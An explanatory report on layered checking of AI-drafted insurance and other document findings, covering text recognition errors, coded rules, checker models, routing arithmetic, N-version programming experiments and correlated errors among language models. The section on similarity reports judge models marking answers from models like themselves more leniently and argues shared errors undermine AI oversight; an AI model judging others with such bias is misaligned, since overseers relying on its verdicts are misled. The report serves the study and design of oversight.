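# Checking AI-written documents with several language models and coded rules: what it catches and what it misses

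## How a file is checked by models, coded rules and people

Insurers, banks and hospitals base many of their decisions on files such as claims, loan applications and patient records. Someone has to read each file, find the facts that matter and write down what follows from them. Many organisations now use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text, for the first reading. The model drafts a finding in seconds, but a wrong draft reads as well as a correct one, so organisations add further checks.

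Every file passes through a pipeline, a fixed sequence of steps in which each step uses the output of earlier ones. A *first model* reads the file and drafts the finding. *Coded rules*, which are checks in ordinary software that give the same answer every time, test things such as dates and sums. A *checker*, which is a different language model or the same one in a new session, reviews the draft. A human *reviewer* sees the checked output and decides or signs. Each layer catches some errors, but the harmful ones are *silent errors*, which no layer flags. Adding layers removes silent errors only to the extent that the layers have different weaknesses.

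### One claim and five kinds of error

Suppose Ana Bregman has an accident policy for the calendar year 2026. It covers outpatient treatment up to €2,000, except that she pays the first €150, and it excludes injuries during paid work. On 9 March she falls on some stairs while carrying boxes for a friend's removal firm and breaks her wrist. Her file contains the policy, a claim form, a doctor's note and the clinic's invoice for €760: consultation €120, X-ray €210, cast €340 and follow-up visit €90. If everything is in order, the insurer owes her €610.

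The pipeline can get this wrong in five ways:

- Misread text: the doctor wrote 9 March, and the recognised text has 19 March.
- Unsupported statement, often called a hallucination: the draft mentions an operation that appears in none of the documents.
- Broken rule or sum: the draft proposes to pay €760 and forgets the €150.
- Wrong judgment from correct facts: the first model reads every word correctly and concludes that Bregman was doing paid work, although the claim form states that she took no money.
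- False or incomplete source document: the clinic billed a follow-up visit that never took place, or the second page of the doctor's note never reached the insurer.

An error's category depends on where it starts, since one error often produces another. Omissions therefore fall into several categories. A paragraph lost in text recognition counts as misread text, an empty required field counts as a broken rule, and a sentence that the model read but gave no weight counts as a wrong judgment.

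### From scan to text

The first step converts scans and photographs to plain text. Traditional recognition software works character by character. Many newer pipelines use a vision-language model, which generates text from an image and can use context where the print is poor.

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared vision-language models with traditional systems on 175 badly degraded pages from the archives of Uruguay's dictatorship. On the median page, the best vision-language model got 1.72% of characters wrong, against 5.74% for the best traditional system. But its average error rate over all pages was 11.17%, slightly worse than the traditional system's 10.23%, because it failed badly on a few pages. The vision-language models skipped passages, corrected spelling without being asked and added fluent words that were not on the page. Names and dates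 are especially at risk because they are hard to infer from context. The usual error rates barely reflect such mistakes. Changing 9 March to 19 March on a 2,000-character page adds only 0.05 percentage points.

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) measured the rewriting directly. The study took 1,455 pages of web text, altered about 5% of the characters and rendered the result in clean print so that every character was legible. Traditional software turned none of the scrambled English words back into the expected word, while Qwen3.5-4B did so for 27% and olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised in documents, for 59%. Gemini-3-Flash also scored 0%, so rewriting is evidently avoidable, but that model processed all four versions of only 456 of the 500 English pages. Scrambled web text differs from an insurance file, where the nearest equivalents are probably drug names, policy numbers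 and unusual surnames. A model that changes Bregman to Bergman on an invoice attaches it to the wrong person.

A text recognition error affects every later layer that works from the recognised text. If 9 March has become 19 March, a checker can notice only if it gets the image or if another document in the file gives the date.

### From text to fields

The first model now receives the text and a schema, which lists the fields the model must fill and the type of value each one takes. It returns a record with the claimant, the date of the accident, the amounts and a proposed finding on cover.

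Much of the accuracy at this stage depends on how the documents are prepared. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes an invoice pipeline in production use and reports how much each step added on a test set of 100 documents. When a language model received the PDF directly, it got every required field right in 60% of documents. Identifying the supplier and document type first raised this to 65%, and splitting batches into single documents raised it to 72.5%. Converting the page layout, including tables, into structured text raised it to 90%, the largest gain of any step.

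A designer also has to decide which fields the model should fill. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes getting this wrong and then fixing it in a system that turned industrial shift logs into structured summaries. The first version used a single prompt for the whole job. Its outputs were all valid JSON, a common text format for labelled fields, but none had all the required sections filled in.

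The engineers then listed every output field in a spreadsheet and checked whether its value was already in the input. More than half of the values were. Software now copies those fields, and the model answers only narrow questions, such as which section a log entry belongs in, with each answer tied to the entry's number. A second program merges the copied fields with the model's answers. It always builds from the source record, so if the model has returned a different value for a copied field, the system keeps the source value and logs the mismatch.

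This raised the share of complete outputs from 0% to 47%. All the remaining failures came from shifts for which the operator had logged no system conditions. The summaries for those shifts had an empty section, so a reader could not tell a quiet shift from a bug. The engineers fixed this by having the output state what the system had examined and that it had found nothing. Completeness rose to 73% and then to 100%. The test used 15 synthetic logs, and the 100% figure measures whether the required content is present, not how often the model's own judgments were right.

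The work on Bregman's file is harder to divide among code, models and people. The policy dates, the limit and the deductible are in the insurer's database, and software should copy them from there. Each invoice amount also has one correct value, but software has to read it from a scan, so the copy is only as accurate as the text recognition. A model or a person should decide whether carrying boxes for a friend counts as paid work.

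### Format checks and coded rules

The cheapest checks come next. *VReAct* (2026), a design for checking AI agents, recommends running inexpensive checks first, so that the operator pays to run a model only where code cannot decide the question.

A format check tests whether all of a record's fields are present and of the right type. It doesn't test whether the values are correct, so a wrong date passes if it is in the right format. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.4's output satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time, but 79.8% of the individual values were exactly right and only 46.9% of records were right throughout. The scoring was strict ("United States" for "American" counted as an error), so some of the gap is harmless. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) scored each field by a standard suited to it, and in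 one domain, sports results, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% of the fields passed. Newer models have replaced the ones in both tests and the scores have presumably improved, but some gap between valid format and correct values is still to be expected.

Coded rules compare values with each other and with fixed limits. For Bregman's claim, they would add up the invoice lines, test the accident date against the policy period and recompute the payment. They catch the forgotten €150 every time. They also catch some misread text. For example, if €340 became €240, the lines would no longer add up to €760. They don't catch 19 March in place of 9 March, because both dates fall within the policy period.

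*Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance prototype, funded by the Casualty Actuarial Society, that combines several of these checks. A model extracts facts from each document in a claim and then combines them into one record. Format checks run on the incoming documents, the extract from each document, and the combined record. Some values must come from a fixed list, so injury severity can only be minor, moderate, major or catastrophic. The model must also give a written rationale and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each value. Cost rules flag contradictions, such as a predicted final cost of $118,000 next to a cost band of $50,000 to $100,000. Lieberthal and colleagues acknowledge that a coherent but incorrect extraction can pass all of these checks.

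In Gosmar and Zenezini's pipeline, automated validation raised accuracy from 90% to 92.5%, a modest gain on a small test. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) studied a different setting, step-by-step reasoning, and found that coded checks that take little compute detected a violation in 22% to 72% of wrong answers, depending on the model.

Rules can also be wrong. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checking programs that language models had written. One was written to take structured data but received a bare user ID, and it rejected all nine correct cases without checking their substance. Incomplete rules are harder to notice. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes software that picks out obligations from policy documents so that a model can turn them into rules. The paper warns that the software's filters may miss obligations that lack an explicit cue or run over several bullet points,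 as exclusions in insurance policies often do.

### What the checker sees

The checker receives the draft and the source documents and returns flags. After the first model, it is the first layer that can flag the finding on paid work as doubtful, because judging that finding requires reading the text.

How well a model finds errors depends heavily on its instructions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models could find errors planted in chains of reasoning. With a generic prompt, they caught 31% of omissions. With a prompt that listed types of error, they caught 79%. Both prompts produced false alarms on 20% of correct chains. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions caught 90% of them but flagged half of the correct chains. Catch rates for contradictions and hallucinations depended much less on the wording. A catch rate therefore means little without the prompt and the false-alarm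 rate.

A reasonable arrangement is to give the checker the first model's conclusions and the source documents, and to keep the model's reasoning for the reviewer. The reasoning contains steps the checker could test, but *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that judging reasoning by its internal consistency assumes that wrong reasoning will look wrong somewhere. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also notes, in its survey of earlier research, that the reasoning a model writes down may not reflect what determined its answer. The same survey describes an alternative called Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions about a draft, answers them independently and then revises the draft. For Bregman, the model would answer "Did the claimant receive payment for the work?" from the claim form, without seeing the draft. Some pipelines also require an *evidence span*, a verbatim passage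 from the source, for each finding.

### Vote, veto or flag

At the routing step, software uses the results of all the checks to decide where the file goes. Different layers can influence that decision through a vote, a veto or a flag. In Gosmar and Zenezini's pipeline, parallel models can vote on a value. Agreement raises the value's confidence score, and disagreement sends the document to a person. A veto stops the file or part of it, while a flag is attached to the record without stopping it. In the claims prototype, malformed input or an empty extract triggers a veto, while contradictory costs only produce a flag (Tran, Lieberthal and colleagues, 2026, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, technical appendix).

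Voting is risky because it counts agreement as evidence, and two models can make the same mistake. Relying on passed rules carries a similar risk. Gosmar and Zenezini's system raises confidence to near certainty when an invoice's sums and dates are consistent, which saves the reviewer work. But an invoice with an invented follow-up visit can also have consistent sums and dates, and the high confidence makes a person less likely to check it.

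The system usually routes files by confidence score. If a score falls below a set threshold, the system abstains, which means it passes the file to a person instead of deciding. In the claims prototype, values with confidence above 0.85 matched expert assessment more than 95% of the time, and those between 0.70 and 0.85 about 85%. These results are encouraging, but they come from only 20 synthetic claims, whose documents a language model had largely written. The two pharmacists who scored the output also differed by two or more points on a five-point scale in 38 of 200 ratings. The confidence score is the model's own estimate, and when the model doesn't supply one, the software uses a preset value, with 0.5 as the last resort.

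The reviewer then sees the document beside the extracted fields, with doubtful fields highlighted. Gosmar and Zenezini report that review took about 45 seconds per flagged document, compared with 120 seconds for fully manual processing. They also report 98.5% accuracy on the 100 test documents after human corrections, which added 6 percentage points, more than twice the gain from automated validation.

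### When a check does not run

Checks are software, so they can crash, time out or lose their configuration. If the pipeline treats a check that didn't run the same as one that found no problems, a file can look clean when it hasn't been fully checked.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports that a typing error in a configuration file could have made its own software for testing AI agents skip a check without notice, turning a failure into a pass. This flaw had not affected any recorded verdict, and the software now guards against it. The software also counts a database check as failed if it times out.

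When extraction from one document fails its checks, Tran and colleagues' claims prototype drops that document, logs the failure and continues with the rest. It flags a file for having too few documents only when fewer than three remain, and the sample configuration lists no required document types. Bregman's file could therefore lose its doctor's note and continue with three documents and no flag for the missing one.

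Counting every failure as an error in the draft also causes problems, because it gives the reviewer too many false alarms. *Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (2026) describes an industrial system that generates data-integration software and sorts every message from its validator before repairing anything. If the validator failed, the system calls it again. It puts known spurious errors and gaps in the test environment into separate categories. It treats the remaining messages as genuine errors and returns each to the step that produced it, for at most five rounds. For a claim file, the sensible default is probably to retry a failed check once or twice, then send the file to the reviewer with a note naming the check that did not run.

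### The arithmetic of 10,000 files

Suppose the first model gets 800 of 10,000 files wrong, and a checker catches 70% of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct files. The checker catches 560 errors, misses 240 and raises 460 false alarms.

The *catch rate*, which researchers call recall, is the share of real errors that the checker flags, here 560 of 800, or 70%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are real, here 560 of 1,020, or 55%. Nearly half of the files sent to the reviewer are correct, even though the checker flags only one correct file in twenty, because correct files far outnumber wrong ones. Of the 8,980 unflagged files, 2.7% are wrong, down from 8% of all files before the check.

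*F1* combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum, and is high only when both are high. In this example it is 0.62. Researchers also use these measures for extraction, where recall is the share of the true values that the model found and precision is the share of the model's values that were right. Of the models Gosmar and Zenezini compared, DeepSeek-OCR had 96.8% precision and 81.6% recall, for an F1 of 88.5%. Mistral-Small-3.2 had lower precision (89.8%) but much higher recall (98.2%).

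The pipeline could send flagged files back to the first model for another try instead of sending them to a person. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) argues that false alarms often do less harm than missed errors because the system can ask again. *Detection Is Not Enough* shows when that holds. Let R be the share of wrong answers that a retry repairs, D the share of correct answers that it damages, and p the checker's precision. Retrying a flagged file gains pR correct answers on average and loses (1 − p)D, so it improves accuracy on average only if p exceeds D/(R + D). If R is 40% and D is 10%, the threshold is 20%, well below our checker's precision of 55%, and the retries repair 224 files and damage 46. If R is 20% and D is 30%, the threshold is 60%, and retrying the same files repairs 112 and damages 138. In the tests that *Detection Is Not Enough* reports, no retry policy improved accuracy significantly.

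If a second checker has the same two rates and its misses are independent of the first one's, it catches 70% of the 240 remaining errors and leaves 72. If it tends to fail on the same files and catches only 30% of the errors the first one missed, 168 remain. The table assumes throughout that false alarms are independent.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
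|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 560 | 240 | 460 | 55% | 0.62 |
| Two, either can flag, independent misses | 728 | 72 | 897 | 45% | 0.60 |
| Two, either can flag, second catches 30% of what the first missed | 632 | 168 | 897 | 41% | 0.54 |
| Two, both must flag, independent misses | 392 | 408 | 23 | 94% | 0.65 |

The last row has the best F1 but misses more than half of the errors. F1 gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, but an insurer probably wouldn't, because a missed error can mean paying a wrong claim.

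The second and third rows have the same number of false alarms, and each alarm takes reviewers the same amount of time. The third row has 168 silent errors and the second has 72 because the two checkers miss the same errors more often in the third. Errors are *correlated* when two models or programs make them on the same inputs more often than chance would produce. Two checkers that each miss 30% of errors would by chance both miss 9% of them, which gives the 72. In the third row they both miss 21%. Measurements on real models show that their errors overlap more than chance would produce. Part of the overlap can come from the pipeline itself. If 100 of the 800 errors begin as plausible misreadings like 19 March, and both checkers read the same recognised text with nothing in the file to contradict it, both will miss nearly all of those 100, however different the two models are.

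## Separately written programs that fail together: a 1986 experiment and its 2026 repeat

Engineers faced correlated errors long before language models existed. In the late 1970s, researchers proposed protecting critical software with *N-version programming*. Several teams, without talking to each other, write the same program from one specification, the document that states what the program must do. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority's answer. Airbus and Swedish State Railways adopted a two-version form with no vote. The slat and flap control system of the Airbus A310 disconnected itself if its two programs disagreed, and the railway's system turned the signals red if its own two did.

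The case for voting assumes that versions fail independently, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of failure in the others. Suppose each of three versions fails on a share p of inputs. The majority fails if exactly two versions fail, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has probability p³, for a total of 3p² − 2p³. If each version fails once in 1,000 inputs, the majority fails about three times in a million, more than 300 times less often than a single version. If all three versions fail on exactly the same inputs, voting does not reduce the failure rate.

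### The 1986 experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar points, tested 15 geometric conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and determined whether to launch an interceptor missile.

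Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the 241 values in each output with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Any difference counted as a failure.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

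If the programs failed independently, their individual failure rates would determine how often two or more failed on the same input. The probability of that is 1 minus the combined probability that none or exactly one fails, and multiplying it by the million inputs gives the expected number of shared failures. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, calculates 127, a tenth of what Knight and Leveson observed. The difference is about 100 standard deviations (z = 100.51, where 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence).

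One shared fault arose because more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, not only when it is 0. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times, and whenever the second failed, the first did too.

### The objections

Most of the published criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent the method, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point about five years later in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

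Avizienis argued that the students had worked too casually and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. His own group at UCLA had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed from six programs before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because a vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input for whatever reason, and many of their own joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated. The UCLA group had not tested whether its programs failed independently. When a NASA-led group ran such a test on 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's, it also rejected independence, which seems enough to answer Avizienis's objection.

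The critics also objected to the use of students. The UCLA experiments had used students too, and the reply mentions a participant with more than ten years of professional experience whose program shared failures with one written by a student with no professional experience.

A third objection is stronger for documents than it was for missiles. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of the programs make the same mistake, so programs that fail in different ways should not count against it. Knight and Leveson answered that a system also fails if it produces no answer when one is needed. That is right for an interceptor, but a claims pipeline that gets three different answers can send the file to a reviewer.

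The choice of program may have exaggerated the effect. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, notes that the launch specification joins many conditions with "or", so an error in one condition stays hidden as long as another is true. When the others are all false, errors in several versions appear together. By Bishop's analysis, this alone could raise joint failures ten- or a hundredfold, which would make the missile program something of a worst case.

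Even so, voting helped. The average program failed on 0.0007 of inputs and the average majority of three on 0.00004, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the majority would have failed on roughly 0.000001. An engineer who relied on the formula for independent failures would therefore have underestimated the risk by a factor of nearly 40.

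### Why separate work is not enough

It is tempting to blame joint failures on teams that copied each other or learned from the same teacher. A model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 shows that neither is necessary. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain it as follows. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program, out of all those that teams might write, fails on input x. Two programs written in complete isolation both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

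probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what independence predicts. The variance can't be negative, so joint failures exceed the prediction unless every input is equally hard.

When some files are harder than others for every model, a majority vote can remove far fewer errors. Suppose three models each get 800 of 10,000 files wrong, and the question has only two answers, such as covered or not covered. If all files are equally hard, a majority vote gets about 182 wrong. Now suppose that 9,000 files are easy, with an error rate of 2%, and 1,000 are hard, with an error rate of 62%. Each model still gets 800 wrong, but the vote now gets nearly 690 wrong. It cuts the errors on the easy files from 180 to about 11 but raises those on the hard files from 620 to about 677, because each model is wrong more often than right on the hard files.

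In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that work by different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, two versions can fail together less often than they would by chance. Only experiments can show whether different language models differ in this way.

### The 2026 repeat

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. They gave the original specification to 23 pairings of an agent system with a model, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each pairing wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 attempts. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Twelve of the other 21 lacked a required file, five crashed and four gave wrong output.

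On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, a much better record than the students'. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if they failed independently (z = 29.20).

Ron and colleagues also counted these joint failures within each language and found 419 in all three cases. Since the total across languages is only 429, these must be almost entirely the same inputs. The other published figures fit a simple explanation in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and hardly any other failures coincide. If so, 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups of three contain at least two of those 18 programs and fail 419 times each. The average across all groups would then be 130.96 failures, close to the 130.99 that Ron and colleagues report.

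The paper presents this average as an improvement, because single programs failed 387.44 times on average. Of the groups, 11,844 (68%) never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The gain is real, and voting does protect against an unlucky choice of program, but much of the gain comes from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been 173. Voting gave little protection against the shared fault, which 37.5% of the programs and 31% of the majorities have.

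Two of the 15 conditions require the program to test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the agents made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie nearly in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. For the circle fault, this seems too lenient on the agents, since the requirement is clear but hard to implement. Two other conditions are ambiguous because the specification leaves unclear whether to test an angle or 360° minus that angle. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but with the rounded comparisons that the specification requires, the two options give different results in borderline cases. The Gemini 3.1 Pro programs tested one angle and the reference program tested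 the other, so the Gemini programs were counted as wrong in those cases.

The experiment covers one small program, with one attempt per combination. The models also share much of their training data, which may well include discussions of this famous specification.

### Does it help to mix models or languages?

In the 2026 repeat, using different agent systems only slightly reduced shared failures. Among pairs of failing programs from different systems, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system. Changing the programming language didn't stop programs from failing together either.

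*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) reports a larger test, in which twelve models solved 224 programming-contest problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and put the rest into groups of three and five that decided by majority vote. They then measured the improvement from voting as a percentage of the improvement the formula predicts for programs that fail independently.

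| What the versions share or vary | Three versions, same | Three versions, mixed | Five versions, same | Five versions, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% | 42% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most, and rewording the prompt made little difference. Some pipelines check a document with the same model that wrote it, in a new session with different instructions. This is the cheapest arrangement and, on this evidence, the weakest. Even mixed models achieved less than half of the possible gain, and five versions did little better than three. The share of fully correct solutions rose from 88% for single programs to 90% with three versions and 91% with five.

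The gain from combining models depends heavily on which models are paired. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain in groups of three and 69% in groups of five. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, solved 97% of the problems, but GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. A company that wants accuracy should therefore find the best single model before it pays to use several.

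Failures overlapped more on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. The failures also had more in common than the test results suggested. When Nogueira and colleagues inspected roughly 650 faulty programs by hand, they found one problem on which 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, most of them because of the same underlying mistake.

Most of the twelve models were small or are now outdated, and stronger models shared fewer failures with the others, so current ones may do better. But contest problems have precise wording and one right answer, while insurance policies often have neither.

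### The policy clause as specification

Every model in a claims pipeline reads the same policy, just as every programmer read the same specification. Ana Bregman's policy excludes injuries during paid work. She took no money for carrying the boxes, but the removal firm's customer presumably paid for the move. The clause could mean work she was paid for or work that anyone paid for. If three models all assume the second meaning, they will all reject her claim, and nobody will notice the ambiguity.

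Ordinary testing tends to leave this kind of error in place. In an early experiment that Bishop reviews, on software for shutting down a nuclear reactor, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found, and 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing catches careless slips easily, but it often misses a plausible misreading of the specification because the people who write the tests read the same text.

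Ambiguity can also make programs disagree. In another reactor project, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a version of the program, and every fault found by comparing the versions came from a gap or ambiguity in the specification. Five of those faults appeared in only one version, because the teams had read the text differently, and two appeared in two versions. An insurer could look for ambiguous clauses by running several models on old claims and seeing where they disagree. It could then write down an interpretation, for example that "paid work" means work for which the insured person receives money. This won't reveal clauses that all the models misread in the same way, so someone also has to check a sample of the unanimous decisions.

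A hard clause needs a different remedy from an ambiguous one. Rewording the clause would not have helped the agents that computed the wrong circle, but tested code for that calculation would have. A similarly hard calculation in a claim might be a deductible that applies once per accident across several invoices.

The 2026 figures also suggest that, when a person is available to review doubtful files, a system should accept an answer only if two models agree and send disagreements to the reviewer. On the 419 difficult inputs, a majority of three programs is wrong in 31% of the possible groups, whereas both programs are wrong in 14% of the possible pairs. Exactly one is wrong in another 48% of pairs, and those cases would go to the reviewer. That is a lot of referrals for the difficult inputs, but an average pair would disagree on fewer than 700 of the million inputs, and about two-thirds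 of those disagreements come from the one very bad program.

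## How often different language models make the same mistake

Suppose the first model wrongly concludes that Ana Bregman was doing paid work, and the insurer has another company's model check the claim. The error goes undetected if the second model reaches the same wrong conclusion. The rate of undetected errors is therefore how often both models are wrong on the same claim, multiplied by how often their wrong answers match when both are wrong. Studies differ in which of these rates they measure, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their results.

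### When both are wrong, do the answers match?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard.

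HELM's questions have three wrong options each, so two models that both picked a wrong option at random would pick the same one a third of the time. When both models were wrong, the average pair picked the same option 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance level to 12.7%, and there the average pair matched 42.3% of the time. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between the two.

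The chance level is calculated as if every wrong option were equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. As with the separately written programs, models can therefore give the same wrong answer without having learned it from the same source. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the 60%, because two models that both answer correctly are then counted as sharing an error.

Models from the same company matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. Kim and colleagues suggest that some wrong answers are closer to the right one and that more accurate models tend to choose them.

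### Twenty models read the same résumés

The same study had 20 models, from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions (1,800 pairs). The researchers rated 450 of the pairs themselves and subtracted their rating from each model's. Between models from different companies, these differences correlated at about 0.65. That probably overstates the models' shared error, because the same human rating enters every difference. If the researchers rated a pair too low, all 20 models' ratings of it would look too high.

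The researchers then simulated up to 20 firms that advertise the same job and interview the quarter of applicants their model ranks highest. If all 20 firms ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. If they all used the same model, 75% would get none. If each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% would get none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of these exclusions were harmful. Using only models from one company, or the latest model from each of the five companies, excluded somewhat more people than choosing models at random.

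In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person, and applicants could choose among their offers. The applicants whom the human raters had scored highest were less likely to find a job when all the firms used one model than when the firms used different models. Firms got the best results with the latest models. Those models' errors overlapped more than those of randomly chosen models, but their higher accuracy outweighed the overlap. Applicants who found a job did best when all the firms shared one model, because the same people then received several offers and could choose among them.

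Applying to more firms helped less when the firms used the same model. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job if all firms used the same model, and about seven times as likely if they ranked applicants at random. Loan applicants who try a second bank after being rejected by the first could face the same problem.

### A similarity score that allows for accuracy

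Two accurate models agree on most files simply because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a score, CAPA, that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. For example, if two models each judge eight of ten claims correctly, choosing from four possible findings (pay in full, pay in part, reject, request documents), they would be expected to agree on about 6.5 of the ten if their mistakes were random.

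1. Observed agreement: both are right on seven claims, both give the same wrong finding on one, and each is wrong alone on one more. They agree on 8 of 10, or 0.8.
2. Expected agreement: independent models would both be right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and would give the same one of three wrong findings with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.013. The total is 0.653.
3. Score: the excess agreement divided by the largest possible excess, (0.8 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42.

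On CAPA, independent models score 0 and identical ones score 1. If the two models were wrong on the same two claims but gave different wrong answers, the score would again be 0.42. An older measure that records only whether each model was right would give 1. The full version of CAPA also uses the probabilities models assign to each answer. If one model puts 70% on "covered" and 30% on "not covered", and the other puts 60% and 40%, their agreement on that claim is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

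Goel and colleagues used the score to test whether a model is lenient towards models like itself. Nine judge models marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that reflects accuracy, since better models are also more similar to a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B (51% against 41%).

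Among 130 models, more accurate models from different developers were also more similar to each other. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. All 130 models date from early 2025 or before.

### Three leading checkers that shared few errors

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) seems to show the opposite. Models read a long research report or the log of a coding agent and judged whether the output met one requirement, which is close to a checker's job. Human annotators had decided the right answer for all 2,458 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared on average only 16.1% of their errors on the research reports and 20.6% on the coding logs.

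On yes-or-no questions, two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer, so Kim and colleagues' measure would be 100% for any pair of models. Peng and colleagues instead measured how often models are wrong on the same case. The usual formula for this overlap divides the number of cases both models got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. If Peng and colleagues used this formula, and the two models made equally many errors, an overlap of 16.1% means that each model shares about 28% of its errors with the other, and an overlap of 20.6% means that it shares about 34%.

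The overlap in models' errors should also be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which depends on how often the models err. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) gives this chance level for each of its comparisons, and on one dataset it is 0.13. The three checkers' scores suggest error rates of roughly 7% on reports and 13% on coding logs. Checkers that erred independently would share about the same percentages of their errors, so even these low overlaps are about four times the chance level on reports and two and a half times on coding logs.

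The three checkers make different mistakes partly because they differ in strictness. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as mandatory, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. Strict checkers typically err by rejecting good work and lenient ones by accepting bad work, and those errors can't fall on the same case. An insurer that pairs two lenient checkers shouldn't expect so few shared mistakes.

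Newer models don't necessarily share fewer errors. In *FinGREAT* (2026), 44 models classified 483 passages from financial filings. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were equally accurate, shared 27 of the 43 errors that at least one of them made, or 62.8%. Each was therefore wrong on 35 passages. If their errors were independent, they would share only two or three. Their error rate of 7% is about the same as that of the checkers on research reports, so the difference in shared errors must come from the task or the models. *FinGREAT* could not determine whether the cause was training data, model behaviour or ambiguous passages.

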